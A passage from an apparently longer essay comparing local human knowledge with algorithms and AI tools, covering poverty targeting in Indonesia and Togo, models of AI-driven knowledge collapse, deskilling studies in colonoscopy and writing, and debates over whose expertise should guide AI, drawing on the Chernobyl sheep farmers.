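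Economists often worry that local leaders will steer money to their friends. Alatas and colleagues tested this by having the neighbourhood head choose who attended some of the meetings, up to seven people. These meetings made no more errors than the open ones, and leaders and their relatives were less likely to get the money under village ranking than under the formula. But only $3 was at stake, so people had little reason to cheat. They might learn to manipulate the meetings if the payments were larger and monthly.

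Tiredness may have caused some of the villagers' errors. The facilitators drew the cards in random order, and villagers seemed to place the first households more accurately than the last, though this could be chance.

The main reason for the difference seems to be that villagers' idea of poverty included more than consumption. Among households with the same formula score, they tended to rank those that consumed more as better off, so they knew something about consumption that the formula had missed. But they ranked widows' households about ten places lower out of 100 than other households with the same consumption per person. They ranked families with ties to local leaders higher, perhaps because such families could get help in a bad year. The village rankings also matched people's own assessments of their poverty better than the formula did.

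So the villagers were partly answering a different question. Some of their "errors" were widows they had deliberately put on the list. An official who saw only the three-point difference in errors would miss this and conclude that the villagers were worse judges.

### Phone records in Togo

When the pandemic reached Togo in 2020, the government had no full register of poor households, and it was a bad time to send officials door to door. *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022) describes using satellite images to find the poorest areas and training a model to predict from phone records which subscribers were poor. The model left out 4 to 21 percent fewer poor people than the government's other realistic options, which relied on location. But it would have left out 9 to 35 percent more than methods that required a complete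 register, which Togo did not have.

The phone model therefore beat the available substitutes for knowing people individually, but it did not beat the kind of survey Indonesia used. Aiken and colleagues did not compare the phone model with a village ranking, so nobody knows which would have found more of the poor. The phone model was fast but could not reach people without a phone.

Another possibility is to rely on what people know about themselves. In a later trial covering 600 Indonesian villages, some households had to apply for aid instead of waiting for officials or neighbours to choose them. Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues report in *Targeting the poor* that requiring applications reached poorer people than the formula did and cost less to run. Village ranking again did less well at identifying the poor. A family usually knows its own situation better than its neighbours do, though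 officials would have to give it a reason not to exaggerate its need.

### Disputes about facts and disputes about what to measure

Some disagreements between people and algorithms are about facts. If a formula puts a family above the poverty line because they own a motorbike, and a neighbour says they sold it last week, someone can check whether they still have it. The path of a hurricane is also a question of fact. In such disputes, both sides would accept the same evidence, so it makes sense to count errors and prefer whichever method makes fewer.

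Comparing error rates doesn't settle a disagreement about what to measure. Officials who define poverty as low consumption and villagers who think a widow needs more help can agree on every fact about her and still rank her differently. The older comparisons have the same limit, because in each one a researcher chose the outcome used to judge the clinician and the formula. Bishop and Trout, in *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment*, mention an equation that predicts the auction price of mature Bordeaux better than expert tasters do, but a taster who prefers a cheaper bottle has not made a mistake about its price.

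People often mix up the two kinds of dispute, as research on the Allegheny tool illustrates. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues found in 2022 that the tool alone would have been 51.0 percent accurate, compared with 46.5 percent for workers who used it. The county then gave them better data, and when they repeated the work in an *Extended Analysis* of the paper (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022), the result reversed, with the tool at 48.4 percent and the workers at 50.4 percent. They now think the data cannot show which is more accurate.

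Stapleton and colleagues also doubt that the comparison was fair. The tool predicted whether the county would receive another report about a child or place the child in foster care, and the workers had other outcomes in mind. They compare this to judging someone's performance "at a game they are not actually playing". The predicted outcomes also depend partly on the decision whether to investigate, because an investigation can lead to a foster placement.

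Their finding about race held up better. In the cases where workers had a choice, investigating every family with a high score would have meant investigating 67.9 percent of Black children and 50.0 percent of white children. The workers, using the tool, investigated 50.2 and 43.1 percent, which reduced the gap from 17.9 to 7.1 percentage points. They also investigated fewer children overall, but that doesn't explain the whole change, because the ratio between the two rates fell too, from 1.36 to 1.16. The gap was 7.8 points before the county adopted the tool, so the workers seem to have kept the tool from widening it but done little to shrink it.

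Whether the smaller gap is an improvement depends partly on facts, such as how many children in danger the workers missed, and partly on how much weight to give the harm that an unnecessary investigation does to a family. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* cites research on how the child welfare system puts families at risk through excessive surveillance. A score that predicts foster placement doesn't measure that harm, even if its predictions are accurate.

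People can change what an algorithm predicts. The Indonesian government could use its 49 facts to predict villagers' rankings instead of consumption, then use the new formula in neighbourhoods that never held a meeting. The formula would probably rank widows lower, as the villagers did. It would also apply the first villages' idea of poverty to others that might not share it.

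## Does relying on AI erode what communities know?

If the Indonesian government did replace village meetings with a formula that imitated them, the formula could slowly crowd out local knowledge, because villagers would have less reason to discuss who among them was struggling. Twenty years later they might be worse at judging who was, while the formula would still reflect the opinions of people who attended the first meetings.

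People have used AI chatbots widely only since late 2022, so nobody has been able to study a community that has used them for a generation. Economists have used mathematical models to show how erosion could happen, and other researchers have run short studies comparing what people do with and without AI. Many of these studies don't measure local knowledge.

### An AI that learns from the people it advises

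Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, start from a standard model of how beliefs spread. Suppose that everyone in a town wants to know how high the river will rise. Each person starts with an estimate, called a signal, that is right on average but contains some error. Every day, people replace their belief with a weighted average of the beliefs of those they listen to, which can include their own:

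pᵢ(t + 1) = Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ pⱼ(t)

Here pᵢ(t) is person i's belief on day t, and Tᵢⱼ is the share of attention that person i gives to person j. If news can travel from anyone to anyone else, the town eventually settles on one belief. All the signals are equally reliable, so the best shared belief would be their simple average. The learning gap is the distance between that average and the belief the town settles on. The two usually differ because the signals of people with more listeners count for more.

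Now the town gets an AI system, which Acemoglu and colleagues call an aggregator. It learns from people's beliefs and gives everyone the same answer, a(t):

a(t + 1) = ρ a(t) + (1 − ρ) Σᵢ αᵢ pᵢ(t)

pᵢ(t + 1) = (1 − βᵢ) Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ pⱼ(t) + βᵢ a(t)

The training weights αᵢ add up to 1 and determine how much each person's belief counts in the AI's training data. Someone who writes a lot online, for example, would have a larger weight. The parameter βᵢ is how much person i relies on the AI, and ρ is how much of its old answer the AI keeps at each update, so a low ρ means fast updating. The AI's first answer is a weighted average of the original signals, but after that it learns from beliefs it has already influenced.

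### A majority and a minority

Suppose the town has two groups, and the majority is twice as large as the minority (π = 2). Two people are three times as likely to be linked if they belong to the same group (h = 3). Members of the majority then give 6/7 of their attention to their own group, because it is twice as large and they are three times as likely to listen to each person in it. Members of the minority give 3/5 of their attention to their own group and 2/5 to the majority.

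The majority has two-thirds of the signals, so these should have a combined weight of 0.667 in the town's final belief. Without AI, their long-run weight w is higher. It satisfies w × 1/7 = (1 − w) × 2/5, which gives w = 14/19, or 0.737.

The table shows what happens if everyone relies on the AI for 30 percent of their belief (β = 0.3) and the AI updates quickly (ρ = 0.1). The learning gaps are for a case where the majority's signals average 1 and the minority's average 0.

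| | Weight of the majority's signals | Learning gap |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 0.667 | 0 |
| No AI | 0.737 | 0.070 |
| AI with 80% of training weight on the majority | 0.762 | 0.096 |
| AI with 67% on the majority | 0.709 | 0.042 |
| AI with 50% on the majority | 0.642 | 0.025 |

The AI makes the town's belief worse if 80 percent of the training weight is on the majority, and better if half of it is. Matching the training data to the population, with two-thirds of the weight on the majority, may seem fair, but it would give the majority too much influence because the beliefs the AI learns from already lean towards the majority after the first day. A weight of about 56 percent would get the influence exactly right, though anything from about 39 to 74 percent would be better than no AI. An AI aggregator can therefore give a minority's knowledge more influence than conversation alone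 would.

The right training weights depend on how segregated the groups are and how much each relies on the AI, which a developer can't know exactly. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore look for weights that improve learning across a range of conditions. They prove that essentially no weights do this if the AI updates faster than a certain threshold, but some range of weights does if it updates more slowly.

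The example gives an idea of why. With two-thirds of the training weight on the majority, raising ρ from 0.1 to 0.9 reduces the majority's influence from 0.709 to 0.681, because the AI's answer stays closer to the original signals. The proof covers only societies more segregated than the one in the example. When the majority is twice the size of the minority, the range of conditions must start above h = 4 and extend past h = 40.

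Training the AI mostly on the minority isn't a safe alternative. If people rely on the AI only a little, such training improves learning when the groups are moderately segregated but worsens it when they are well mixed or very separate.

### Many local AIs or a global one

Acemoglu and colleagues also compare a global aggregator with local ones. Suppose a coastal group knows about tides and an inland group knows about soil. Each topic has its own aggregator, which trains only on the group that knows the topic. That group also relies on it more than the other group does. These local aggregators improve learning on both topics compared with having no AI. Replacing them with a single global aggregator worsens learning on at least one topic.

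This result depends heavily on its assumptions, so it does not prove in general that universal AI crowds out local knowledge. The global aggregator has to use the same training weights for every topic, so if it gives more weight to people on the coast to get the tides right, it will do worse on soil. People who know nothing about a topic also start with a belief of zero, which everyone else averages in as if it were information, so any training weight on these people does harm.

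A real language model can give people different weight on different subjects, drawing on what sailors have written when someone asks about tides and on what farmers have written when someone asks about soil. The comparison also leaves out differences in data quality, so a local aggregator does no worse for having few people to learn from, whereas a clinic with records of only 25 patients would. The theorem shows a real drawback of giving people the same weight on every subject, but it doesn't show that one large model must do worse than many small ones.

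An experiment with actual language models supports part of the idea. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, divided a fixed amount of text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small language model. After training, the copies wrote the text for the next round. Hodel and West shuffled this text, divided it among the copies again, and repeated the process for ten rounds. The single model did best at first but deteriorated quickly, and four models had the best average over all the rounds.

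However, Hodel and West divided the text at random, so none of the copies specialised in anything. The benefit they found from having several models could therefore exist without any local knowledge. The models were also thousands of times smaller than today's leading ones, although the benefit grew when they tried a somewhat larger model.

### Good advice and a shrinking stock of general knowledge

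In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) worry about an AI that gives people excellent advice about their own situation. In their model, a good decision takes both general knowledge that a community shares, such as how diseases work, and context-specific knowledge about one case, such as a particular patient's symptoms.

People who make an effort to learn gain both knowledge that helps with their own problem and knowledge that others can use. For example, a programmer who tracks down a rare bug fixes their own system and may also discover something useful to other programmers. But the programmer does it for the fix. If an AI can supply the fix, the programmer makes less effort and discovers less that others can use.

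General knowledge also goes out of date, for instance when new diseases appear, so a community has to keep replacing it. Let X be the stock of general knowledge, measured by how precisely people can estimate the facts they share, and let E be the community's total effort. From one period to the next,

1/X(t + 1) = 1/(X(t) + λE(t)) + d

where λ is how much a unit of effort adds to the stock and d is how fast the world changes. The reward for effort depends on two things. It falls as the AI gets more accurate, because there is less left for people to find out about their own case. It also falls as X shrinks, because knowing about a case is less useful to someone who doesn't understand the subject.

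This is nearly the reverse of the usual complaint about AI, such as Green and Viljoen's warning that general methods might crowd out local knowledge. In the model, the AI is very good at the "particular circumstances" that Hayek thought no central planner could know, and the community loses general knowledge instead. The reversal is only partial because each community builds up its own shared stock of general knowledge. The Bugis captains' scheme for forecasting tides could count as general knowledge, since many captains shared it, but it was also local to them.

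### The conditions for collapse

In this model, general knowledge can collapse to zero only if people's effort is very sensitive to its reward. The threshold for this sensitivity, or elasticity, is 4, at which a 10 percent fall in the reward reduces effort by about a third.

The threshold of 4 comes from the case where little general knowledge is left. Keeping a small stock X from shrinking takes effort proportional to X². The reward for effort is proportional to √X, so if effort responds to reward with elasticity ε, people make an effort proportional to (√X)^ε, or X^(ε/2). When ε is above 4, this effort falls faster than the required X² as X gets smaller, and the remaining knowledge is lost.

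Even with an elasticity above 4, a community that starts with enough general knowledge can keep it if the AI is not too accurate. A community that starts below a tipping point loses all its general knowledge, and once the AI passes a certain level of accuracy, every community does. If the elasticity is below 4, general knowledge settles at some positive level, though a more accurate AI still lowers that level.

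People may gain at first as AI gets more accurate, but beyond some point the loss of general knowledge outweighs the better advice. MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) describes a policy that follows from this, in which a temporary moratorium on AI agents lets general knowledge recover before a permanent cap limits their accuracy. The cap would be hard to set because, in a very large community where collapse is possible, the best level of accuracy is more than 80 percent of the level that causes collapse. A regulator with a poor estimate could easily allow too much. In the model, better ways of sharing what people learn always help, without this risk.

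The most questionable assumption is that advice about a particular case is worthless without general knowledge. This may be true of a doctor who can't interpret a recommendation. But a driver can follow spoken directions without knowing the city, and a captain can use a compass without having learned the old tide scheme. In such cases, a community could lose its shared knowledge and still make good decisions, as long as the tool worked.

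### What the critics say

In *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) agree that people have too little reason to produce knowledge that mostly benefits others. But they point out that nobody has measured the elasticity on which collapse depends. It probably differs between jobs. Doctors and lawyers have to keep learning because of licences, legal liability and their reputations, whereas someone whose effort nobody checks may stop learning as soon as an AI can do the work.

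Kallel and El Louadi also object that the model leaves no room for AI to produce general knowledge. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures, has given biologists a great deal of it, and they mention similar systems in mathematics and weather forecasting. This seems a strong objection to the basic model. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar partly anticipate it in an extension where AI generates some data itself, so that general knowledge shrinks but never disappears.

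They also object that the model has fixed categories of knowledge, so it can count what people lose but not the new skills they develop by working with AI. They add that people have raised similar alarms before. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates warns that writing will make people forgetful. Kallel and El Louadi accept that AI agents may be different, because writing stored the results of people's reasoning while an agent can do the reasoning for them. Finally, they object to the cap on accuracy because no company wants to make its product worse and governments would struggle to agree on a limit. Those are good reasons to look for another remedy, but they don't make collapse less likely.

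They suggest testing the model by checking whether AI advice gets worse as general knowledge shrinks, which they call its most distinctive prediction. But in the basic model the AI's accuracy is fixed, and only people's ability to benefit from its advice declines. Advice that stayed accurate would therefore count against Kallel and El Louadi's version of the argument more than against the original.

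Hollis Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that everyone in the model is the same age and learns only for their own benefit. Robbins draws on research by the anthropologist Kristen Hawkes and colleagues, who found that about a third of adult women in every population studied are past childbearing age and still productive. These women do much of their work for children and other dependents. Older experts can similarly help preserve knowledge by teaching others and correcting mistakes, and an AI that advises beginners doesn't remove the experts' reasons for doing so.

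Such experts would add a constant amount of effort, g, to E in the equation above. Even if everyone else stopped learning and X fell to zero, the next period's stock would be 1/(1/(λg) + d), which is more than zero. Robbins is therefore right that a few dedicated experts would prevent complete collapse, though general knowledge could still settle at a very low level.

It is less clear where the next generation of experts would come from. People who never learn to forecast the tides can't teach it when they are older. Robbins mentions a related concern that automating entry-level jobs will deprive beginners of the chance to work beside experts. Losing that chance may matter even more for local knowledge, which often only a few people have and which may not be written down.

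### Fewer questions on Stack Overflow

On Stack Overflow, programmers ask and answer technical questions in public. Kallel and El Louadi cite research by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues (2024), who found that the number of questions fell by about a quarter in the six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. This fall is relative to similar platforms and to places with restricted access to ChatGPT, so a general decline in programmers' interest in such sites is unlikely to explain it. Activity has continued to fall since. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar mention a similar pattern on Wikipedia, where people read and write less on subjects for which ChatGPT is a good substitute.

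This is the most direct evidence for the process in the collapse model, because a public answer is the kind of by-product that may disappear when people get private help. But fewer public questions don't necessarily mean that programmers know less. Kallel and El Louadi point out that programmers may be working through the same problems in private chats and company wikis. A count of questions also doesn't measure how many of the missing ones would have led to a new answer.

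The knowledge shared on Stack Overflow is mostly general, such as how a programming language handles dates. A company's programmers may also know that its billing system fails on the last day of the month, but they would have had little reason to post this on the site even before ChatGPT. The decline in posting is therefore evidence about shared technical knowledge, not local knowledge.

### Endoscopists with and without AI

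In a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some hospitals use AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of what happened to doctors' own detection rates after four Polish centres introduced such a tool.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study in which Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced endoscopists performed without AI before and after their centres introduced an AI tool. The endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 procedures in the three months before the tool arrived, and in 22.4 percent of 648 procedures in the three months after. The rate fell by 6 percentage points, though the true fall could plausibly be as small as 1.6 points or as large as 10.5.

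A fall of that size would matter to patients, but AI may not have caused all of it. Nobody assigned the procedures at random, and the patients who had a colonoscopy without AI after the tool arrived may have differed from earlier patients. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, likewise warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

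A later study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies at three Norwegian clinics. Each endoscopist worked without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

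| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the less experienced group while they had it. Once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients, this group did about as well after losing the AI as before getting it. The experienced group's performance didn't change significantly at any stage. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about a separate study, also describes that study's findings as reassuring.

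The Norwegian study is better designed for this question because its three stages were planned in advance, but its results can't rule out a modest loss. For the experienced group, they are compatible with anything from a 24 percent fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12 percent rise. The seven less experienced endoscopists were still learning their job, so improvement from ordinary practice could have hidden some damage from the AI. Three of them also performed no more than 25 procedures in the last stage.

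Both studies are about skill. An endoscopist who moved between Poland and Norway could use the same skill to spot adenomas, because they look much the same in both countries. If the Polish result is right, people can lose a practised skill within months, which makes it more plausible that other kinds of knowledge can erode too. But neither study tested knowledge particular to one hospital's staff, such as how the nurses at Duke got a busy doctor to take a risk score seriously.

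### Indian writers and American suggestions

In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) studied something closer to local knowledge. They recruited 60 people in India and 58 in the United States who had always lived in their own country. Each person wrote four short texts in English: pieces about a favourite food, a celebrity and a festival, and an email asking the boss for two weeks' leave. The researchers randomly assigned some participants to receive suggestions of up to ten words from the language model GPT-4o as they typed.

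Agarwal and colleagues measured how similar the Indian and American texts were on a scale where 1 means identical. The average similarity was 0.48 without AI and 0.54 with it. They also trained a program to predict which country a writer came from, and it was right 90.6 percent of the time without AI and 83.5 percent with it. For the emails alone, its accuracy fell from 82.9 to 60 percent, so the change went beyond Indians mentioning fewer Indian foods and festivals.

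Some of this convergence is unsurprising, because the AI wrote about half of the Indian participants' text and 42 percent of the Americans', and people who accept phrases from the same model will sound more alike. Texts also became more similar within each country. But the AI moved Indians' writing further towards the way Americans write without it than it moved Americans' writing towards the Indians'. Better grammar doesn't seem to explain this difference, since the AI reduced errors by similar amounts in both groups.

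The statistical tests probably make the similarity result look more certain than it is, because they treated thousands of pairs of texts as independent even though each text appeared in dozens of pairs. The program that predicted the writer's country gives the result some separate support.

Most of these results concern style, but a few examples involve local knowledge. One Indian participant writing without AI described worshipping the goddess Laxmi at Diwali, lighting earthen lamps and honouring cows. Another, writing with AI, mentioned lights, sweets, gifts and "happiness and warmth". Someone writing without AI described cooking biryani in the Malabar style, with nutmeg, and eating it with lemon pickle and date chutney, while a description written with AI referred to biryani's "rich flavors and spices".

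The AI's first suggestion for a favourite food was always pizza or sushi, and for a festival it was always Christmas. Indians chose sushi in three texts written with AI and in none written without it. The share of Indians who wrote about Christmas hardly changed, from three of 24 to five of 36. Agarwal and colleagues say these numbers are too small for a firm conclusion about what people chose.

The participants who left out the goddess presumably hadn't forgotten her. They were paid $2 to write at least 50 words on each subject, and accepting a suggestion saved time. Their texts lost detail, which isn't yet an erosion of what they know. It could contribute to erosion if later models were trained on millions of such texts and then gave the same generic description of Diwali to people who had never celebrated it. This would resemble the loop in the first model, where an AI learns from beliefs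 it has already shaped. Agarwal and colleagues studied a single session, so they couldn't observe whether this happens.

### When the tool doesn't know the workplace

The collapse model assumes that AI gives accurate advice about a person's own situation. Moss, Watkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Context Collapse* that people at work often can't get such advice. They interviewed 15 professionals in the United States and Canada who used generative AI regularly, including a radiologist, an accountant and an animator. Most also showed the researchers how they used it.

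The radiologist had asked for possible diagnoses for an adult male patient and got children's diseases and diseases of the uterus. A research analyst looking for doctors who had worked in nuclear medicine in Canada kept getting physicists with doctorates. After a biologist told a chatbot that a technique was best for one experiment, the chatbot kept recommending it when asked for new ideas.

Developers try to solve this by giving models more documents and longer records of past conversations. Moss and colleagues argue that stored information loses value when circumstances change, and that a system can mix up situations that people keep apart. For example, a lawyer may have similar documents from two clients but must not use one client's information to help the other. In a game studio, artists may use copyrighted pictures as references for early sketches but have to keep them out of later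 production. Newcomers learn such rules from colleagues, and nobody may think to write them down.

The people Moss and colleagues interviewed had found ways to cope. Some kept a separate conversation for each project. One asked for eight-sentence summaries and cut them down to the two or three sentences that suited a newsletter. Others used AI mainly for tasks with many acceptable answers, such as brainstorming.

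These interviews are evidence of tools that lack local knowledge, not of people losing it. Moss and colleagues present this lack as a barrier to adopting AI. They chose a small number of frequent users to interview, so their findings can't show how common the problem is or how many organisations it has deterred from using AI.

For now, the tool's mistakes may protect what people know, because people need that knowledge to notice them. The radiologist could tell at once that the suggestions didn't fit the patient. A tool that read the whole medical record and stopped making such mistakes would be more useful, but it would give the next radiologist less reason to learn to catch them.

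## Whose expertise should guide an AI tool?

It makes sense to let a radiologist overrule a chatbot that suggests a disease of the uterus for a male patient, but it is harder to say who should decide when a tool affects a whole town. Residents, nurses, programmers and the elected council may all claim a say, for different reasons.

### Knowledge, stake and authority

People can deserve a say because they know something relevant, because they will bear the consequences, or because they hold legitimate authority over the decision. These grounds can be called knowledge, stake and authority, and different people often hold them. A geologist who lives abroad may know best whether a dam is safe. The people downstream have the most to lose and may know nothing about dams. The council has the authority to approve the dam even if its members face no flood risk and don't understand dam engineering.

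Knowledge, a stake in the outcome, and authority each justify a different role in guiding an AI tool. Someone's knowledge is a reason to believe them, and the more often they are right, the stronger that reason is. A stake is a reason to consult or compensate someone, even if they are usually wrong about the facts. Authority is the right to make the final decision, and whoever has it should answer for the result.

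Arguments from situated knowledge often shift from what people know to what they have at stake. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025) quotes the view that communities have "knowledge, expertise and interests" that AI development needs, as if an interest were a kind of knowledge. *The Last Vote* (2025) argues that AI governance lacks legitimacy because stakeholder groups have knowledge that nobody else can supply, and it proposes giving these groups a veto over high-risk uses. A veto may be fair, but unique knowledge is a poor reason for one, because a group can share what it knows without controlling the decision.

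Treating residents' knowledge and their stake in a tool as a single reason to give them a say can also hurt them, though it is meant to help. If residents deserve a say only because of what they know, they lose it once a developer has written their knowledge down or a model predicts better than they do, whereas a say based on their stake lasts as long as they have to live with the tool.

*The Right to AI* (2025) lists democratic legitimacy separately from arguments about knowledge, and bases it on the principle that the people a decision affects should have some input. That principle doesn't specify whether they get a hearing, a vote or a veto. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) points out that crowdsourcing an AI system's rules is compatible with both democracy and epistocracy (rule by those who know best). A company could count thousands of opinions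 as votes or give them to its own experts as evidence.

### Sheep farmers after Chernobyl

In May 1986, storms dropped radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident on the hills of Britain, including Cumbria in northern England. Officials first said the fallout would have no effect, but on 20 June the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the affected areas. Scientists expected the ban to last about three weeks. Brian Wynne, who studies how the public deals with science, interviewed Cumbrian sheep farmers for *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992).

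*The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK* explains where the three weeks came from. Lambs excrete caesium fast enough to halve its concentration every 12 days. After 21 days, a lamb would have 2^(−21/12), or about 30 percent, of what it started with, provided it didn't eat any more. The scientists assumed the soil would bind the caesium before new grass could absorb it. Research had shown this for lowland clay, but the Cumbrian hills have acid, peaty soil, where caesium stays mobile, so the grass took it up and the sheep kept eating it. The government extended the ban indefinitely, and six years later about 150 Cumbrian farms were still under restrictions.

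The research on clay was sound, but it was a mistake to apply it to peat without checking. A hospital could make the same mistake by adopting a sepsis model from elsewhere without checking it. The farmers didn't know the soil chemistry either. Some ecologists told Wynne that they had known and had warned the government, but that physicists dominated the official advice. So officials may have ignored other scientists as well as farmers.

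The farmers did know about hill sheep. Officials advised them to keep lambs longer on the cleaner grass in the valleys. The farmers knew the valleys had so little of this grass that it would "be reduced to a desert in days", which would also harm the next year's lambs. Scientists then fenced sheep into plots to test whether bentonite, a mineral that binds caesium, would reduce contamination. The farmers warned that sheep used to roaming would lose condition behind fences and ruin the experiment. The scientists ignored them and later abandoned the experiment for the reason the farmers had given.

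The scientists' bad advice cost farmers money. Farmers could sell marked sheep at very low prices or wait for the contamination to fall, and the scientists advised waiting. Some who waited missed the deadline for compensation.

Many farmers also believed that the caesium came from Sellafield, a nearby nuclear complex. Scientists replied that the ratio of two forms of caesium pointed clearly to Chernobyl. It later emerged that only about half of the caesium came from Chernobyl, and the rest from sources including weapons tests and a 1957 fire at Sellafield. The farmers were right to doubt the official account, but some of their reasons were better than others. They remembered the secrecy about the fire, and the same experts had just made two wrong predictions, which are good reasons to distrust a source. Some also thought that steam from Sellafield's cooling towers had carried the caesium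 to the hills, but they had little evidence for this except that Sellafield was nearby.

### Experts without certificates

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans, in *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), agree that the scientists should have learned from the farmers. But they reject the phrase "lay expertise", because a layperson is by definition not an expert. They call the farmers "experience-based experts", people with specialised skill but no certificate. Most of the public lacks this skill, and so do most scientists, so a physicist who has never worked on caesium in sheep counts as a layperson on that subject.

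Collins and Evans worry about where to limit participation. Researchers had shown that certified scientists shouldn't settle technical questions alone, but had not said who else should help. If the farmers were right because they were laypeople, any layperson's opinion about caesium should count. Collins and Evans instead ask whether someone has "contributory expertise", meaning enough expertise to add something to a field. A person with "interactional expertise" can hold a useful conversation with such experts but can't do their work. The farmers had contributory expertise in hill sheep, so they didn't need to learn radiochemistry. The scientists only needed to learn to talk to them, or to have someone who understood both sides act as a go-between.

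Collins and Evans accept that people with a stake also have rights, but treat these rights as political. On their view, a resident with no special knowledge can vote on whether to have a nuclear plant but has no special standing on how caesium behaves in peat. This clearly separates knowledge from stake, but its weakness is that somebody has to decide whose experience is relevant. Collins and Evans exclude astrologers but admit they can say little about why, beyond appealing to the way of life of Western science, and the government's scientists could have excluded the farmers just as easily.

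Wynne replied in 2003 and again in *Elephants in the rooms where publics encounter "science"?* (2008). He says he never claimed that the public knows more than scientists about technical questions, only that "publics know better than you think they do". He sees the dispute as mainly about who decides what the question is. Officials who treat nuclear power purely as a safety issue leave out other concerns, such as who controls it and whether people can trust them. Wynne thinks every citizen is qualified to help decide which concerns count.

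This is a good argument about authority, but it would be just as good if the farmers had known nothing about sheep. Collins and Evans could accept much of it, since they already leave non-technical questions to politics. The remaining dispute is over whether anyone can separate technical questions from political ones. In Cumbria, the scientists measured contamination over areas large enough to hide differences between farms in a single valley. The size of those areas seems like a technical choice, but it could determine which farmers were allowed to sell their lambs. Wynne seems right that such choices are partly political, which is a reason to involve both farmers and scientists in them. People can still ask what each group knows.

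### The case for prioritising marginalised knowers

Standpoint theory offers a more specific reason to consult some people before others. Applied to an AI tool, the argument needs six premises:

1. What people can easily learn depends on their social position.
2. On some subjects, marginalised people are better placed to learn than the people who usually design tools.
3. This tool depends on one of those subjects.
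4. The particular people the designers consult have learned what their position allows them to learn.
5. The designers can't get the same knowledge as well in some other way.
6. Designers should give priority to people who know what the tool requires and the designers lack.

The designers should therefore give these people priority on this subject. Few people dispute the first premise, and the second is the thesis of epistemic advantage, which has some support on some topics. Premises 3 to 5 depend on the tool, so designers have to check them for each one. The conclusion applies only to this subject.

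The philosopher Olúfẹ́mi O. Táíwò, in *Being-in-the-Room Privilege* (2020), accepts the basic ideas of standpoint theory but thinks people apply them badly, mostly by taking the fourth premise for granted. A journalist named Helen offered him a story she had given up because she didn't know what it was like to be Black. Táíwò is Black, but he hadn't grown up in the kind of poor neighbourhood she had in mind either. American immigration law had favoured his parents as skilled workers, which helped him get into advanced classes and university and become a professor whom a journalist might call. These advantages made him available as a spokesman, but they also made him unlike the people he was supposed to speak for.

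Táíwò warns that such deference leads to "elite capture", in which a group's most advantaged members control its agenda and resources. He also doubts that suffering usually teaches people much, since "oppression is not a prep school". Insight takes deliberate work, as the achievement thesis holds. He relies mostly on his own experience and gives no data on how often spokespeople mislead. He also grants that deference often improves on what came before. But his point about who gets selected would apply to almost any advisory panel.

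He would rather bring together people who aren't yet talking to each other. In 2014, the water supply in Flint, Michigan, changed, and within a month residents noticed that their tap water was discoloured and smelled bad. The state's environmental agency said the water was safe, and later left two contaminated samples out of a report on lead. The residents found scientists with laboratories and handed out sampling kits to their neighbours. They knew something was wrong, but they needed the laboratories to prove how much lead was in the water.

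People within a community also disagree. After Chernobyl, many lowland farmers bought marked sheep cheaply from hill farmers and sold them at a good profit once the caesium had gone. The hill farmers had divided loyalties because many had relatives who worked at Sellafield, so they told Wynne their suspicions in private but kept them from journalists. An official who held a public meeting would have heard a different "local view" from the one Wynne heard in interviews.

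On a stronger version of the second premise, indigenous people have a different kind of knowledge from scientists. Arun Agrawal's *Dismantling the Divide Between Indigenous and Scientific Knowledge* (1995) examines this claim as it appears in writing on economic development. Its supporters say that the two kinds of knowledge differ in subject matter, method and how closely they are tied to a place. Agrawal thinks that such a sharp divide can't be sustained. According to Case Western Reserve University's summary of his article, Western development projects failed because planners ignored local conditions, so Western knowledge depends on context too. And anyone who recommends one group's methods to another assumes that indigenous knowledge can be used outside the place it came from.

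The Cumbrian case supports Agrawal. The scientists' knowledge of caesium was specific to lowland clay, while the farmers' warning about fences was a general claim about cause and effect that an experiment bore out. Wynne found the farmers readier than the scientists to reflect on the limits of what they knew, whereas some writers Agrawal discusses describe indigenous knowledge as a closed system whose holders don't realise there are other ways to see the world. Agrawal also mentions societies that bar women from men's communal houses and from seeing sacred objects, so what outsiders record as a community's knowledge may belong only to the men.

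If Agrawal is right, whether a claim is indigenous shouldn't affect how much designers trust it. Indigenous people may still have a right to control what others do on their land, and Agrawal himself wants them to have more autonomy. That right comes from their stake in the land and their authority over it, so it doesn't require a special kind of knowledge.

### When to defer to a machine

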